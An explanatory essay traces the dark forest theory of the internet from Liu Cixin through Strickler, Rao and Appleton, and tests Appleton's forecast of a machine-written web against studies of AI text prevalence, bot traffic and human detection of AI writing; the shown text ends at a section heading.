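# Generative AI and the Dark Forest Internet: Maggie Appleton's Essay and the Dark Forest Anthology

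## From Liu Cixin's dark forest to the cozy web

The dark forest theory of the internet is that people have stopped being themselves on the open web, because being noticed there has become dangerous, and have moved their real conversations into private channels. Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, proposed it in a newsletter in May 2019, borrowing the image from the Chinese science-fiction writer Liu Cixin. Within about two weeks, the essayist Venkatesh Rao had named the private channels the "cozyweb" and the designer Maggie Appleton had combined both ideas in one drawing. Appleton returned to the subject in January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to forecast what generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video) would do to the public web. A 2024 book, *The Dark Forest Anthology of the Internet*, reprinted the main essays.

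Strickler mainly uses "dark forest" to mean the place people flee to, while Appleton later uses it to mean the place they are fleeing.

### Liu's argument

Liu's novel *The Dark Forest*, the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*, came out in Chinese in 2008 and in English in 2015. In it he offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have heard from no other civilisation when the universe has so many planets fit for life. One character, Ye Wenjie, gives another, Luo Ji, two axioms. The first is that survival is every civilisation's first need. The second is that civilisations keep expanding while the total matter in the universe stays the same, so in the long run they compete.

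Liu adds two conditions that, together with competition, force civilisations to hide. The first is the chain of suspicion. We cannot know whether a distant civilisation is peaceful. Even if it is, it may doubt that we are, or that we trust it, and so on without end, and civilisations light years apart cannot resolve these doubts by talking. The second is the "technological explosion", in which a primitive civilisation may leap ahead of its neighbours in very little time by cosmic standards, so even a weak civilisation may become a threat. Under these conditions, a civilisation that discovers another has a reason to destroy it at once, even without malice, because it won't risk its existence on a guess.

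The argument holds even if only some civilisations reason this way. A few that attack any others they detect are enough to make revealing oneself fatal, so the survivors are the ones that kept quiet. On this view, we should expect a crowded universe to be silent.

### Strickler's newsletter

Strickler sent his essay to a private list of 500 subscribers on 19 May 2019, according to *The Dark Forest Collection*, a proposal from Metalabel, the publishing venture he later started. Metalabel reissued it with two sequels as *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet trilogy* (2024). The last of the three, *The blessing and the thirst* (April 2021), explains his thinking most fully and quotes his own retelling of Liu. A forest at night is full of animals, but they keep silent because the predators are out, so a visitor might think it empty. Strickler thought the internet was going the same way, with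 people driven off by "the ads, the tracking, the trolling, the hype, and other predatory behaviors".

In his twenties he had blogged almost daily and had no trouble being himself online. Now he had a reputation to protect, and the possible gain from a public remark no longer seemed worth the unwanted attention it might bring. So he saved his real thoughts for places such as the newsletter itself, and he noticed others doing the same in group chats and in podcasts with few listeners. He described these refuges as "non-indexed, non-optimized, and non-gamified," meaning that search engines do not list what people say there, and nobody tunes it for reach or keeps score.

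By Strickler's account, the essay spread beyond the 500 to hundreds of thousands of readers, many of whom found it a year later, during the pandemic.

Strickler thought the retreat was harmful. He argued in 2021 that when ordinary people go quiet in public, the people who remain are those who seek money, influence or power by dominating public spaces. Their noise drives out more people, which increases their share of the conversation. He compared those who retreat to the hippies of the 1970s, who withdrew into communes and self-help while the wider culture moved against their values. One of his examples was Gamergate, the 2014 harassment campaign in the video-game world. Its main forum on Reddit had about 10,000 readers, or 0.17 per cent of the readership of Reddit's general gaming forum, yet it still got the attention of the press. The example shows that a small, organised group can look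 like a crowd. It is weaker support for his claim that withdrawal and domination reinforce each other, since he has no evidence that the campaigners succeeded because other people had left.

He also acknowledged that bad things happen in the refuges. Organisers of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol had used private Facebook groups and encrypted chats, which were dark forests as he used the term.

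### Rao's cozyweb

In *The Dark Forest Anthology of the Internet* (2024), a post on his blog Ribbonfarm, Rao recalls that he had finished his essay and was about to publish it when he came across Strickler's, and that he paused for about fifteen seconds to add a reference. People often describe Rao's essay as a reply to Strickler's, and Appleton has called it a direct response. By Rao's account, though, the two writers noticed the same migration separately, which is slight evidence that it is real, although both moved in much the same technology circles.

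In *The Extended Internet Universe*, Rao was interested in how the private spaces of the cozyweb work. These spaces included Slack workspaces, messaging apps, private groups, shared storage such as Dropbox, and email. On the public web, publishers put up pages and users click on links. In the cozyweb, people cut and paste text, images, addresses and screenshots from one live stream of messages into another. These spaces have good tools for keeping people out but poor ones for connecting things, so much of their content is hard to link to or search for, and easily lost. Rao allowed that some people went there because they were afraid or had been hurt, and others simply because they liked small groups.

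Rao also drew a map of the internet with risk on one axis and privacy on the other. The private, high-risk corner holds the dark web, which includes drug markets and is unrelated to Strickler's dark forests. The cozyweb occupies the private, low-risk corner, and Rao insists that most of it is dull: "Pajama web rather than cloak-and-dagger web." The advertising web is in the public, low-risk corner, where businesses try to get past people's email and into their private spaces. Rao left the public, high-risk corner almost blank. Appleton's forest would go there, if anywhere, although Rao measured risk by the security people need and she meant social risk.

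Rao explained the decline of the public web mostly by incentives rather than fear. He thought online material could be free, open to the public, or good, but only two of the three at once. Increasingly, he wrote, the only reasons left for giving content away at scale were bad ones related to manipulating crowds.

### Appleton's drawing and the two senses

Appleton studied cultural anthropology before she went into technology. When she lectured on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, she was a designer at Elicit, an AI research lab whose tools help people understand scientific literature.

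Appleton's *The Dark Forest and the Cozy Web* (2019) is a drawing with a short commentary. It shows the web as a cross-section of ground. Predators roam the forest on top, and people shelter from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn recruiters in burrows underneath, which stand for Slack channels, WhatsApp groups, Discord chats and Telegram streams. The drawing made the two essays fit together by settling an ambiguity that Strickler had left open.

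Erin Kissane, in *Against the Dark Forest*, a late 2024 essay on the site wrecka.ge, found the ambiguity in Strickler's original text, which says in one sentence that the internet is becoming a perilous dark forest and in the next that it is becoming a number of beneficial dark forests that protect people from the peril. Strickler mostly kept to the second usage. By 2021 he was describing "Dark Forests" as havens, in contrast to the "Open Forest" of social media, and his May 2026 newsletter, *Seven years in the forest*, still describes people "retreating from public view into the dark forest". Appleton could use "dark forest" for the danger alone because she had Rao's term, "cozy web", for the refuge. Kissane thinks this change gave Appleton more to work with, but it also left readers with two incompatible vocabularies. One reader, in a note on Kissane's essay at BMann Consulting, also titled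 *Against the Dark Forest*, was puzzled to find the term explained in opposite ways and concluded that Strickler's good forests are the cozy web.

The predators changed too. Strickler's were mostly things that people and companies do to one another. Appleton's 2019 list includes tracking bots, but the rest are humans: advertisers, clickbait writers, influencers, trolls, and "reply guys", the men who answer everything a stranger posts. In January 2023, Appleton's *The Dark Forest and Generative AI* put bots first and warned that people who reveal themselves risk attack by "automated predators". She still included human predators. In a talk she first gave in Toronto that April, Appleton (2023) described a woman who tweeted happily about spending her mornings in the garden, drinking coffee and talking with her husband, and got a pile of resentful replies. But she expected the machines to be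 the predators that multiplied.

Liu's reasoning only partly applies to either version. His civilisations stay isolated because they can trust nobody. People who leave Twitter for a group chat hide from strangers but still talk with friends, because the chain of suspicion breaks between people who know each other. In a line that Kissane quotes, Strickler says private spaces let us be ourselves "because we know who else is there". The penalty for exposure is also milder online. Someone who is shamed there can lose their job, but most exposure has no such consequence. After his first essay, Strickler made himself tweet twice a day, and nothing bad happened. He gave up after a few weeks because he disliked how much he had begun to crave attention. Liu's civilisations could not safely try such an experiment. His hunters also stay as quiet as their prey, since noise would expose them too. Advertisers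 and trolls, however, depend on being loud, so Appleton's forest is silent only in the sense that people are hard to hear in it.

Bogna Konior has written separately under Strickler's title, in a 2020 pamphlet, *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*, and a Polity book published in November 2025. She stays closer to Liu. As Gauntlett explains in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet, and two other books*, she concludes that concealment is a mark of intelligence in machines as well as people, and that no friendlier internet is coming.

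The burrows have a drawback that Strickler's worry about power does not cover. Appleton pointed out in her talk that nobody can search them from outside, so people are putting shared knowledge into private databases they don't own. Rao goes much further in *Dead Forest Theory*, a later essay that he labels as AI-assisted. He argues that each private community, besides being hidden, has built up so much of its own history, jokes and assumptions that an outsider who obtained its documents still would not understand what was going on. Animals in a dark forest could call to one another if they chose, but Rao thinks these communities are losing that ability. He offers an extended comparison to black holes but no data, so his argument is best read as a conjecture about where the retreat leads.

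### An empty forest or a dark one

In his first essay, Strickler asked whether our universe is "an empty forest or a dark one". For the web, his answer was that people are still there but keeping quiet. Adherents of the dead internet theory claim instead that people have largely gone and that most of the internet now consists of bots and automated content. The mild version of the theory involves no conspiracy. In the strong version, someone, usually the US government together with large corporations, arranged this deliberately to control what people think and buy.

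Appleton attributes the dead internet theory to 4chan, an anonymous message board, and quotes from it the claim that most of the internet is "empty and devoid of people". The attribution is loose, but 4chan did have a large part in spreading the idea. Know Your Meme's *Dead Internet Theory* traces it to an anonymous post of 16 September 2019 on either 4chan or Wizardchan, a similar board; it is unclear which. On 25 September 2020 a user copied the post to 4chan's board for the paranormal and asked for opinions, drawing more than 330 replies within days. On 5 January 2021 a user named IlluminatiPirate shared it on another forum, Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe. This version reached the wider public through an article by Kaitlyn Tiffany in *The Atlantic* that August. Boing Boing's *The weird new conspiracy theory that the Internet has been dead* (2021) quotes a passage from Tiffany's article which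 shows that Appleton's quotation appears in the Agora Road thread. Since IlluminatiPirate was passing on an older text, the phrase may well have been on 4chan before that. The Week's *What is the dead internet theory?* also describes versions circulating on 4chan and similar forums from the late 2010s, and credits the 2021 post with giving the theory its present form.

The original poster, IlluminatiPirate, relied on impressions: internet acquaintances had vanished without a goodbye, threads from 2015 had reappeared a year later with the same replies, and popular fiction felt so formulaic that an algorithm must be writing it. All of these have ordinary explanations, and the dates also fit poorly with the strong version of the theory. IlluminatiPirate put the death of the internet in 2016 or early 2017, when no publicly known language model could have sustained a forum argument. Boing Boing's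 writer dismissed the government plot as obvious nonsense but thought the part about selling things was close to the truth. Companies were indeed filling the web with material meant to manipulate customers, but they did so openly and for profit, without needing a conspiracy.

That leaves the mild version, which Appleton puts as "we're overrun with bots". It is compatible with Strickler's picture, since automated junk can pile up in the public spaces people are leaving and may be one reason they leave. In January 2023 she thought most people already took it for granted, and she forecast how much worse the problem would get once language models could write the junk.

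## Appleton's forecast of a machine-written web, and the counts that test it

In January 2023 Appleton wrote that the dark forest, her term for the dangerous public web, was "about to expand". Over the previous six months, companies had launched a series of products, including Jasper and Copy.ai, that write advertising copy, blog posts and social media updates. She thought they were very good at it, mainly because OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the language model behind many of them, on text from the web. She expected search marketers to publish billions of coherent, dull articles, one for every phrase people might type into Google. She expected others to connect a language model to Zapier, a service that links web applications, and have it publish LinkedIn posts, tweets and corporate blogs by itself. She claimed that the coming volume would be different enough from the existing junk to matter,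 and that it would bury original thinking and make other people hard to find.

Appleton makes the same case at greater length in a talk she first gave in Toronto that April. The online transcript combines that version with her revisions for four later conferences, the last in November 2024. A passage that describes a paper of April 2023 as just over two weeks old must come from Toronto. She later added the 49 machine-written "news" sites found by the monitoring firm NewsGuard and the generated travel guidebooks on Amazon. The demonstration of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, comes from the 2024 versions, as do the Facebook pictures, including a "crab Jesus" with more than 200,000 engagements. These later examples are early evidence on the forecast and shouldn't count as part of it.

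### The price of an article

Appleton's argument starts from cost. People write slowly and need to eat and sleep, while ChatGPT, she said, cost $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. She treated a token as about a word, and at that rate 100 articles of 1,000 words each would cost 20 cents. Appleton mistakenly says two cents. A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so the real cost would have been nearer 27 cents, but these differences don't affect her argument. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a 2026 study by a search-marketing firm, puts the cost of the human alternative at hundreds of dollars.

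As a demonstration, Appleton asked Blaze, a writing tool for marketers, for an article on why plant-based meat is morally wrong, a view she doesn't hold, and got 700 words ready to publish. A lobbyist could generate a hundred such articles and optimise them for Google in a day. She expected this higher-quality spam to get past existing filters, and thought the defences would need a few years to catch up.

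Appleton predicts that machines will write a great deal and that what they write will get in readers' way. The first prediction could come true without the second, because an article has to reach readers before it can get in their way. Her arithmetic leaves out the work of getting people to see it.

### Nigel and the Genetic Guardians

Tools like Blaze return one output per request. Appleton worried more about AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps. Software runs the language model in a loop of reviewing what is known so far, choosing an action such as a web search or a post, and checking the result, until the job is done.

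Appleton imagined a man called Nigel who has written a book, *Why Nepotism is Great*, and gives an AI agent his social media accounts to promote it. The agent schedules tweets based on the book, reworks them for LinkedIn and Facebook, writes a weekly newsletter for six months, produces a 24-part YouTube series and podcasts in Nigel's voice, and replies to others who write about nepotism. It keeps the volume low enough that a moderator would believe Nigel did it all. She guessed that one person in a hundred now has the energy for this much self-promotion and that 99 could do it with agents, though she didn't claim they would.

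Her other example was the Genetic Guardians, a lobby for gene editing that starts 1,000 agents, each posing as a separate influencer with a website, social accounts, books and short documentaries. The agents appear on one another's podcasts. Each publishes no more than a person plausibly could, so none looks suspicious alone, and a reader who sees the same opinion from a dozen of them may mistake it for a consensus. Appleton called this "almost doable right now".

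Something close to it came to light in December 2025. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* describes Doublespeed, a startup funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A hacker who got into its systems could control more than 1,000 phones that the company used to manage hundreds of AI-generated accounts. According to a longer extract of the article that worldecology.info (2026) reposted, he supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts, about 200 of which were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. Doublespeed needs the phones because platforms look for accounts that don't behave like people, and real phones make the imitation better. The 20 cents doesn't cover the cost of these phones, which helps explain why a thousand influencers are harder to produce than a thousand articles.

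Unlike Doublespeed's accounts, which were selling things, the Guardians wanted to change minds. The nearest political case uses human faces. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reports on "ghost creators" whose nearly identical videos attacking Democrats reach millions of viewers. That reach doesn't show that the videos persuade anyone. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether they affect public opinion.

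### Why it matters who wrote it

People often object to Appleton that language models can state more well-documented facts than most humans and write better than many, so more of their text should make the web more reliable. She had some sympathy with this, but answered with three differences between generated and human writing.

One of Appleton's three arguments concerns contact with reality. Human readers compare what others write with their own experience and then write new accounts, a cycle she credits with producing science, art and literature. She argues that a model has only the written record, "a fuzzy memory of reality", and cannot check its claims against the world. This argument has held up least well of the three. Earlier in the same talk, she describes agents that search the web and run code, which is a form of checking, though mostly of text against other text.

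Human and machine writing also differ in social context. People speak from a settled position in a society and adjust to their listeners, while a model takes on whatever character the prompt specifies. But its training text over-represents English-speaking westerners who wrote a lot on Reddit, so publishing more of its output reinforces an already dominant view of the world. Appleton found the prospect of a monoculture "exceptionally tragic".

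Her last point is that generated writing offers no chance of a relationship. She had made friends by replying to strangers' essays, but a generated article has no author to reply to. Better models don't weaken this argument. It is weaker when people use AI to tidy up their own writing, because they can still reply. This matters for the counts below because several of them combine AI-written and AI-edited text.

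She also expected a cycle in which people read what models produce and reuse it as their own work, and developers train new models on the result. She borrowed the phrase "human centipede epistemology" for this. The original training data had at least started from somebody's experience of the world, but each repetition would weaken that connection until the only basis for a claim was that a language model had once made it. Specifically, she feared that paper mills would publish scientific findings that nobody had tested.

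Researchers have a narrower worry, called model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier ones. Jathan Sadowski of Monash University calls this "Habsburg AI" (University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) think the web now holds enough AI text to make collapse a practical concern for the first stage of training, when a model learns from text gathered in bulk. They expect later stages to avoid the problem because those mostly use newly made data. They leave open whether collapse occurs when many different models train on one another's output, or only when a single line of models trains on its own. So far, though, AI writing has been getting better, and Graphite judges the improvement to be rapid.

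### How much of the web is AI text

Appleton never said how much text machines would write, so no count can refute her outright. But in 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90 per cent of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Every count since has been far below that.

Dolezal and colleagues, of Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, took monthly samples from the Archive's Wayback Machine over 33 months between August 2022 and May 2025. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one page from any site. They took the longest paragraph from each page, kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran it through Pangram v3, commercial software that estimates from statistical patterns whether AI wrote or heavily edited a text. The share of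 new websites with AI-generated or AI-assisted text rose from about zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35 per cent by mid-2025. The researchers dated each page by when the Archive first saved it, so some pages counted as new are probably older, which would make 35 per cent a slight underestimate.

A lower figure got more attention in August 2026. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found significant signs of AI authorship on 10 per cent of the pages it sampled from a July 2026 snapshot of the web. The study drew 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots that the nonprofit archive Common Crawl made between January 2021 and July 2026.

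The 10 and the 35 per cent are compatible because they cover different sets of pages. A snapshot contains everything still online, including pages from years before ChatGPT, while Dolezal and colleagues looked only at pages as they appeared. When Bestvater and colleagues restricted the July 2026 sample to pages dated after ChatGPT's release, they also got 35 per cent. If AI wrote almost none of the older pages, an overall share of 10 per cent would mean that a little over a quarter of the snapshot was newer than ChatGPT (10 ÷ 35 ≈ 0.29). That assumes undated pages resemble dated ones, and they may not. According to the methodology the Pew Research Center published with the study, only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and these aren't a random subset.

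The two studies are also not fully independent, since both rely on detectors from the same company, Pangram. Pew used an open model and checked it against Pangram's commercial one on 62,370 pages. The two agreed on 96 per cent of the pages, but detectors that label most pages human will often agree by chance. The open model also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT as machine-written, and nearly all of these were presumably false alarms. These errors make a verdict on any single page doubtful, but they are too small to produce the rise.

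Two other pieces of evidence don't depend on Pangram alone. Graphite ran 55,400 articles through Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and found the same trend with each. Bestvater and colleagues counted words and punctuation on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and early 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and the use of a list of words that language models favour, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. Some of that increase may come from people picking up the wording and punctuation of the models they use.

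Graphite's own figure is higher, with AI mainly writing 49.9 per cent of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026. *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*, from Search Engine Journal, attributes most of the gap to sampling. Graphite counted only articles and listicles, while Pew's sample included forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI.

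More surprisingly, the share of AI articles in Graphite's count stopped rising. It reached 36 per cent a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48 per cent after two years, then stayed near 50 per cent from early 2025. Graphite suspects that marketers lost interest when AI articles did badly in search, and a separate study by the firm found that they mostly don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. The firm sells search marketing, so the finding suits its business, and it hasn't measured how many people read either kind of article. Its detectors may also miss AI text that people have reworked. Graphite tested them on articles straight from a model, but Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many writers now use AI for outlining, drafting or editing.

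The flood of machine-written articles that Appleton forecast arrived within two years, but if Graphite is right about search, it hasn't filled the first page of Google as she expected.

### What changed along with it

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had got worse. They surveyed 853 American adults about six suspected effects of AI text, then checked whether a measure of each effect rose or fell with the AI share from month to month. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

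| Suspected effect of more AI text | Respondents who agreed | Correlation with AI share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower range of ideas | 60.9% | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| More factual errors | 75.1% | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| More cheerful, sanitised tone | 72.0% | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Fewer links to outside sources | 69.9% | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Longer text with less in it | 60.7% | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappearing | 83.0% | 0.24 | 0.17 |

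(The published answers on factual errors add up to 110 per cent, so one of them must be a misprint.)

Only the effects on ideas and tone reached statistical significance. AI pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than human pages were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about double. That fits Appleton's fear of a monoculture, but it doesn't show that AI caused the change. The AI share climbed through almost the whole period, so it would correlate with anything else that was rising. Neighbouring months also resemble each other, which makes the p-values overstate the evidence. Comparing AI pages directly with human ones avoids the problem of timing, but the differences could come from the kinds of site that use AI. In Pew's 2026 samples, AI text was about ten times as common on .com addresses as on .edu or .gov ones, and sales pages tend to be positive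 and similar to one another whoever writes them.

The study's null results call for the same caution. To measure accuracy, 50 recruits each checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles over 33 months, fewer than eight a month. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate rise in errors. The style test compared how many three-letter sequences pages shared, which is a crude measure of a writer's voice. The study does not support the popular belief that AI text has made the web less accurate, but it couldn't have ruled that out.

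### Visits by bots

Other counts measure web traffic. In June 2026, Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites, announced that bots had overtaken people online. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that bots were making 57.5 per cent of requests for web pages. Prince had expected them to overtake people in 2027. Thales, a French security company, puts the bots' share at 53 per cent and says they overtook people in 2023.

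These figures count visits. A crawler that copies a page for a search engine adds a visit but writes nothing, so bots could make 90 per cent of visits to a web written entirely by people. One person's question can also produce many requests. An engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* explains that a research agent may run 20 searches to answer it.

Even as a measure of visits, the June announcement marks less of a turning point than it seemed to. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that, on Cloudflare's averages for 2025, humans made only 43.5 per cent of page requests and bots of all kinds made the other 56.5 per cent. Cloudflare (2025) attributed just 4.2 per cent to AI bots, not counting Google's crawler, which serves both search and AI training. flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump* objects that people still account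 for about two thirds of Cloudflare's traffic once images, scripts and other files are included. A browser fetches dozens of such files with each page and a crawler often skips them, so whether people or bots are ahead depends on what is counted. The blog also points out that Cloudflare sells a service that charges crawlers for access. Calling Prince a liar goes too far, since SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) reports that he described the data as "a bit messy".

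Traffic from agents of the kind Appleton imagined is growing fast from a very low base. Osmonbekov cites the security firm HUMAN's figure of a 7,851 per cent rise in a year, but according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the firm's findings, agents remained a tiny percentage of total traffic. In 2025, 77 per cent of agent traffic went to product search pages.

### Is the internet dead?

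Osmonbekov took the traffic figures to mean that the dead internet theory had become "a measurable fact". Counts of bot visits can't establish that, because the theory is about who writes what is posted online.

The counts of text do not support the strong version of the theory, which involves a deliberate plot. AI writing begins to rise when ChatGPT comes out, about six years after the internet's supposed death, and is concentrated on commercial sites. Dolezal and colleagues attribute its growth largely to economic incentives. The detector, Pangram v3, fails to recognise text from two of OpenAI's older models, so a low reading for earlier years proves little, but this limitation is not evidence of a plot.

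The mild version, that bots have overrun the web, is roughly true of visits, and was before generative AI, but it exaggerates how much of the text is machine-written. About a third of new pages are written at least partly with AI, and about half of new articles are written mainly by AI, but AI accounts for only a tenth of what is online. These samples also leave out most of the places people talk. Common Crawl collects public pages, so it underrepresents sites that require a login, including much of the social media Appleton was worried about and all of the cozy web. When people give up blogs for group chats, they are still online, but their new writing isn't counted.

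In October 2025 Strickler stated that bots now post more than humans. The closest support is Graphite's figure for that quarter, which put machine-written articles at 50.9 per cent. That lead is smaller than the error rates of Graphite's detectors, and the figure covers only articles. For social media, SiliconANGLE repeats an estimate that bots generate around 40 per cent of Facebook posts, which would still leave people with the majority, but it does not name the studies behind the estimate.

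## Proving you are human online

In her January 2023 essay, Appleton expected machine-written text to make people doubt one another. Anyone who found a new favourite blog or TikTok account would have to ask whether a whole person was behind it, and writers would have to show that they weren't language models. She called this the reverse Turing test. In the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a computer, and the computer tries to convince the judge that it is the human. In Appleton's version, a person has to convince readers who assume that everyone online is a model.

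Appleton's essay offers five ways to prove you are human online, and her talk adds several more. Most rely on something models could not do in early 2023, and on readers noticing the difference.

### How well people can tell

Models can now pass Turing's original test. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen ran it with nearly 500 people, in five-minute chats and, in a replication, fifteen-minute ones. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 per cent of the time when the researchers gave the model a character to play, so most of the humans in that condition failed the reverse Turing test. Without a character, judges picked the model 36 per cent of the time.

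People do little better with other kinds of material. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that accuracy clustered around chance. Only two of the 24 results on text were clearly above 50 per cent. That count is a little too strict, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. For example, two raters spotted AI-written applications to a physical therapy course with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy, but their results don't count as clearly above chance because there were only two of them. People may also do better when they expect a machine. In one of the studies, people warned that their chat partner might be an AI were right 85 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for those not warned, though only 21 people took part.

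Practice with AI writing tools seems to matter more. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer hired nine freelancers to judge short non-fiction articles, half of them from American newspapers and magazines and half from a model given the same headlines. The four who seldom or never used AI for writing were close to guessing. The other five used it often, and their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, even though some of the AI articles were written under instructions to sound human. They looked for overused words, formulaic structure and a lack of originality. But one of the five caught only 17 per cent of the articles by o1-pro, a newer model, and none of the o1-pro articles that were meant to sound human. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that frequent AI users were no better than others at recognising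 AI translations.

Appleton cited an older study, *Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023), which compared 50 abstracts from leading medical journals with 50 that ChatGPT wrote from the same titles. Four members of the research team judged 25 abstracts each, knowing that some were fake. They identified 34 of the 50 generated abstracts (68 per cent) and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 real ones (14 per cent). Appleton thought these results still favoured people, but expected that to change.

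At such error rates, the chance that an accused writer is human depends on how common AI text is. If AI wrote a third of what people read, roughly its share of new web pages, then of every 300 texts, 100 would be by AI and 200 by humans. Readers as good as Gao's reviewers would flag 68 of the AI texts and 28 of the human ones, so 28 of the 96 flagged texts, or 29 per cent, would be by humans. If AI wrote only a tenth of the texts, most of the flagged ones would be by humans.

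| Judges | AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Human share of flagged texts if a third are AI | Human share of flagged texts if a tenth are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers in Gao and colleagues | 68% | 14% | 29% | 65% |
| Infrequent AI users in Russell and colleagues | 56.7% | 51.7% | 65% | 89% |
| Frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues, on average | 92.7% | 4.0% | 8% | 28% |

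When infrequent users flag a text as AI-generated, the flag is almost uninformative, because 65 per cent of the texts they flag would be human, compared with 67 per cent of all the texts. A writer who wants to look human to these readers has to give them a sign that is much easier to recognise.

### Writing what a model could not

Appleton's first proposal was to draw on lived, local and recent experience, an idea she took from the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. He argued that people, unlike language models, share a world they can consult to settle disagreements. Writers could mention place names, local knowledge, niche interests, and friends who are real but not famous. They could also refer to recent events, which Appleton compared to a hostage holding up yesterday's newspaper. At the time, ChatGPT had no information about events after 2021 and couldn't look anything up. Models can now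 search the web, so mentioning recent events no longer shows that a writer is human. Models still have no lived experience, but they can invent a home town, and a stranger can't easily check a writer's friends or childhood.

Personal detail should work better on people who know the writer. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this by building an AI impersonator of Wellyanto, the lead author. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro access to 434,085 messages from about ten years of his chats, plus a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. His friends and colleagues then chatted with two unnamed partners and had to say which was him. They chose the model over a friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose Wellyanto himself over the model in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. Judges also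 struggled in an earlier version with three humans and no model, identifying their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds.

The game was harder than real life in one respect, because its design discouraged questions a suspicious friend would ask, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" Players had to discuss a set topic, like rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, students did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could quiz one another about campus life. Shared private knowledge may therefore still be a useful test, as long as nobody has given the model the messages that contain it.

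Appleton's second proposal was to be original, critical and sophisticated. In 2023 she compared language models' output to a B+ college essay, "never truly insightful or original (at least for now)". She expected standards for people to rise, since a person would add no value by writing a literature review that a machine could write well. Models have since become capable of original work, so an original idea is no longer evidence of a human author. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

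AI writing may still be more predictable on average. *StoryScope* (2026) compares stories that humans and five models wrote for the same 10,272 prompts. Software could separate the two groups by their narrative choices even after the researchers edited the stories for style, scoring 93.9 per cent on a measure where 100 is perfect. The human writers also tended to make rarer choices. But a reader can tell little about one story from an average, and doesn't have the study's 304 measured features to go by. Many real people would also fail a test of originality; Appleton herself said that most writers are mediocre.

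Her third proposal was to use slang, jargon, memes and in-group dialect. She borrowed the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between *la langue*, which she explained as the formal language of dictionaries and schools, and *la parole*, the speech of everyday life. She argued that a model had captured *la langue* at one moment, and that none would be able to keep up with the weird and changing *parole* of the internet. But models learned from Reddit as well as from dictionaries, and they can now look up a new meme. A casual manner can even help them pass as human. GPT-4.5 was so convincing because it played an introverted, nerdy student who was into internet culture. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 557 pairs of chats from the same research. Human judges had correctly identified the human in 69 per cent of pairs when the model had no character to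 play, but in only 40 per cent when it did.

In her talk Appleton also suggested writing in languages for which models had less training data, such as Welsh or Catalan. Ramos's review offers a little support, since one of the two text results clearly above chance came from 576 readers of Hungarian stories, who were right 66 per cent of the time. That doesn't show that the language was the reason, and in another study 20 university instructors judging machine translations into Arabic were right only 28 per cent of the time, much worse than chance. Writing in Welsh also limits how many people can read the text.

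Appleton expected another defence, publishing in audio and video as well as text, to work for only another 6 to 12 months. For voices, that was too pessimistic. All three voice studies in Ramos's review found that people did clearly better than chance at telling real voices from generated ones, and 36 Korean listeners were right three times out of four. Pictures offer less protection, since people in one study recognised only 29 per cent of the images from one recent generator as AI-generated.

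### Certificates and tokens

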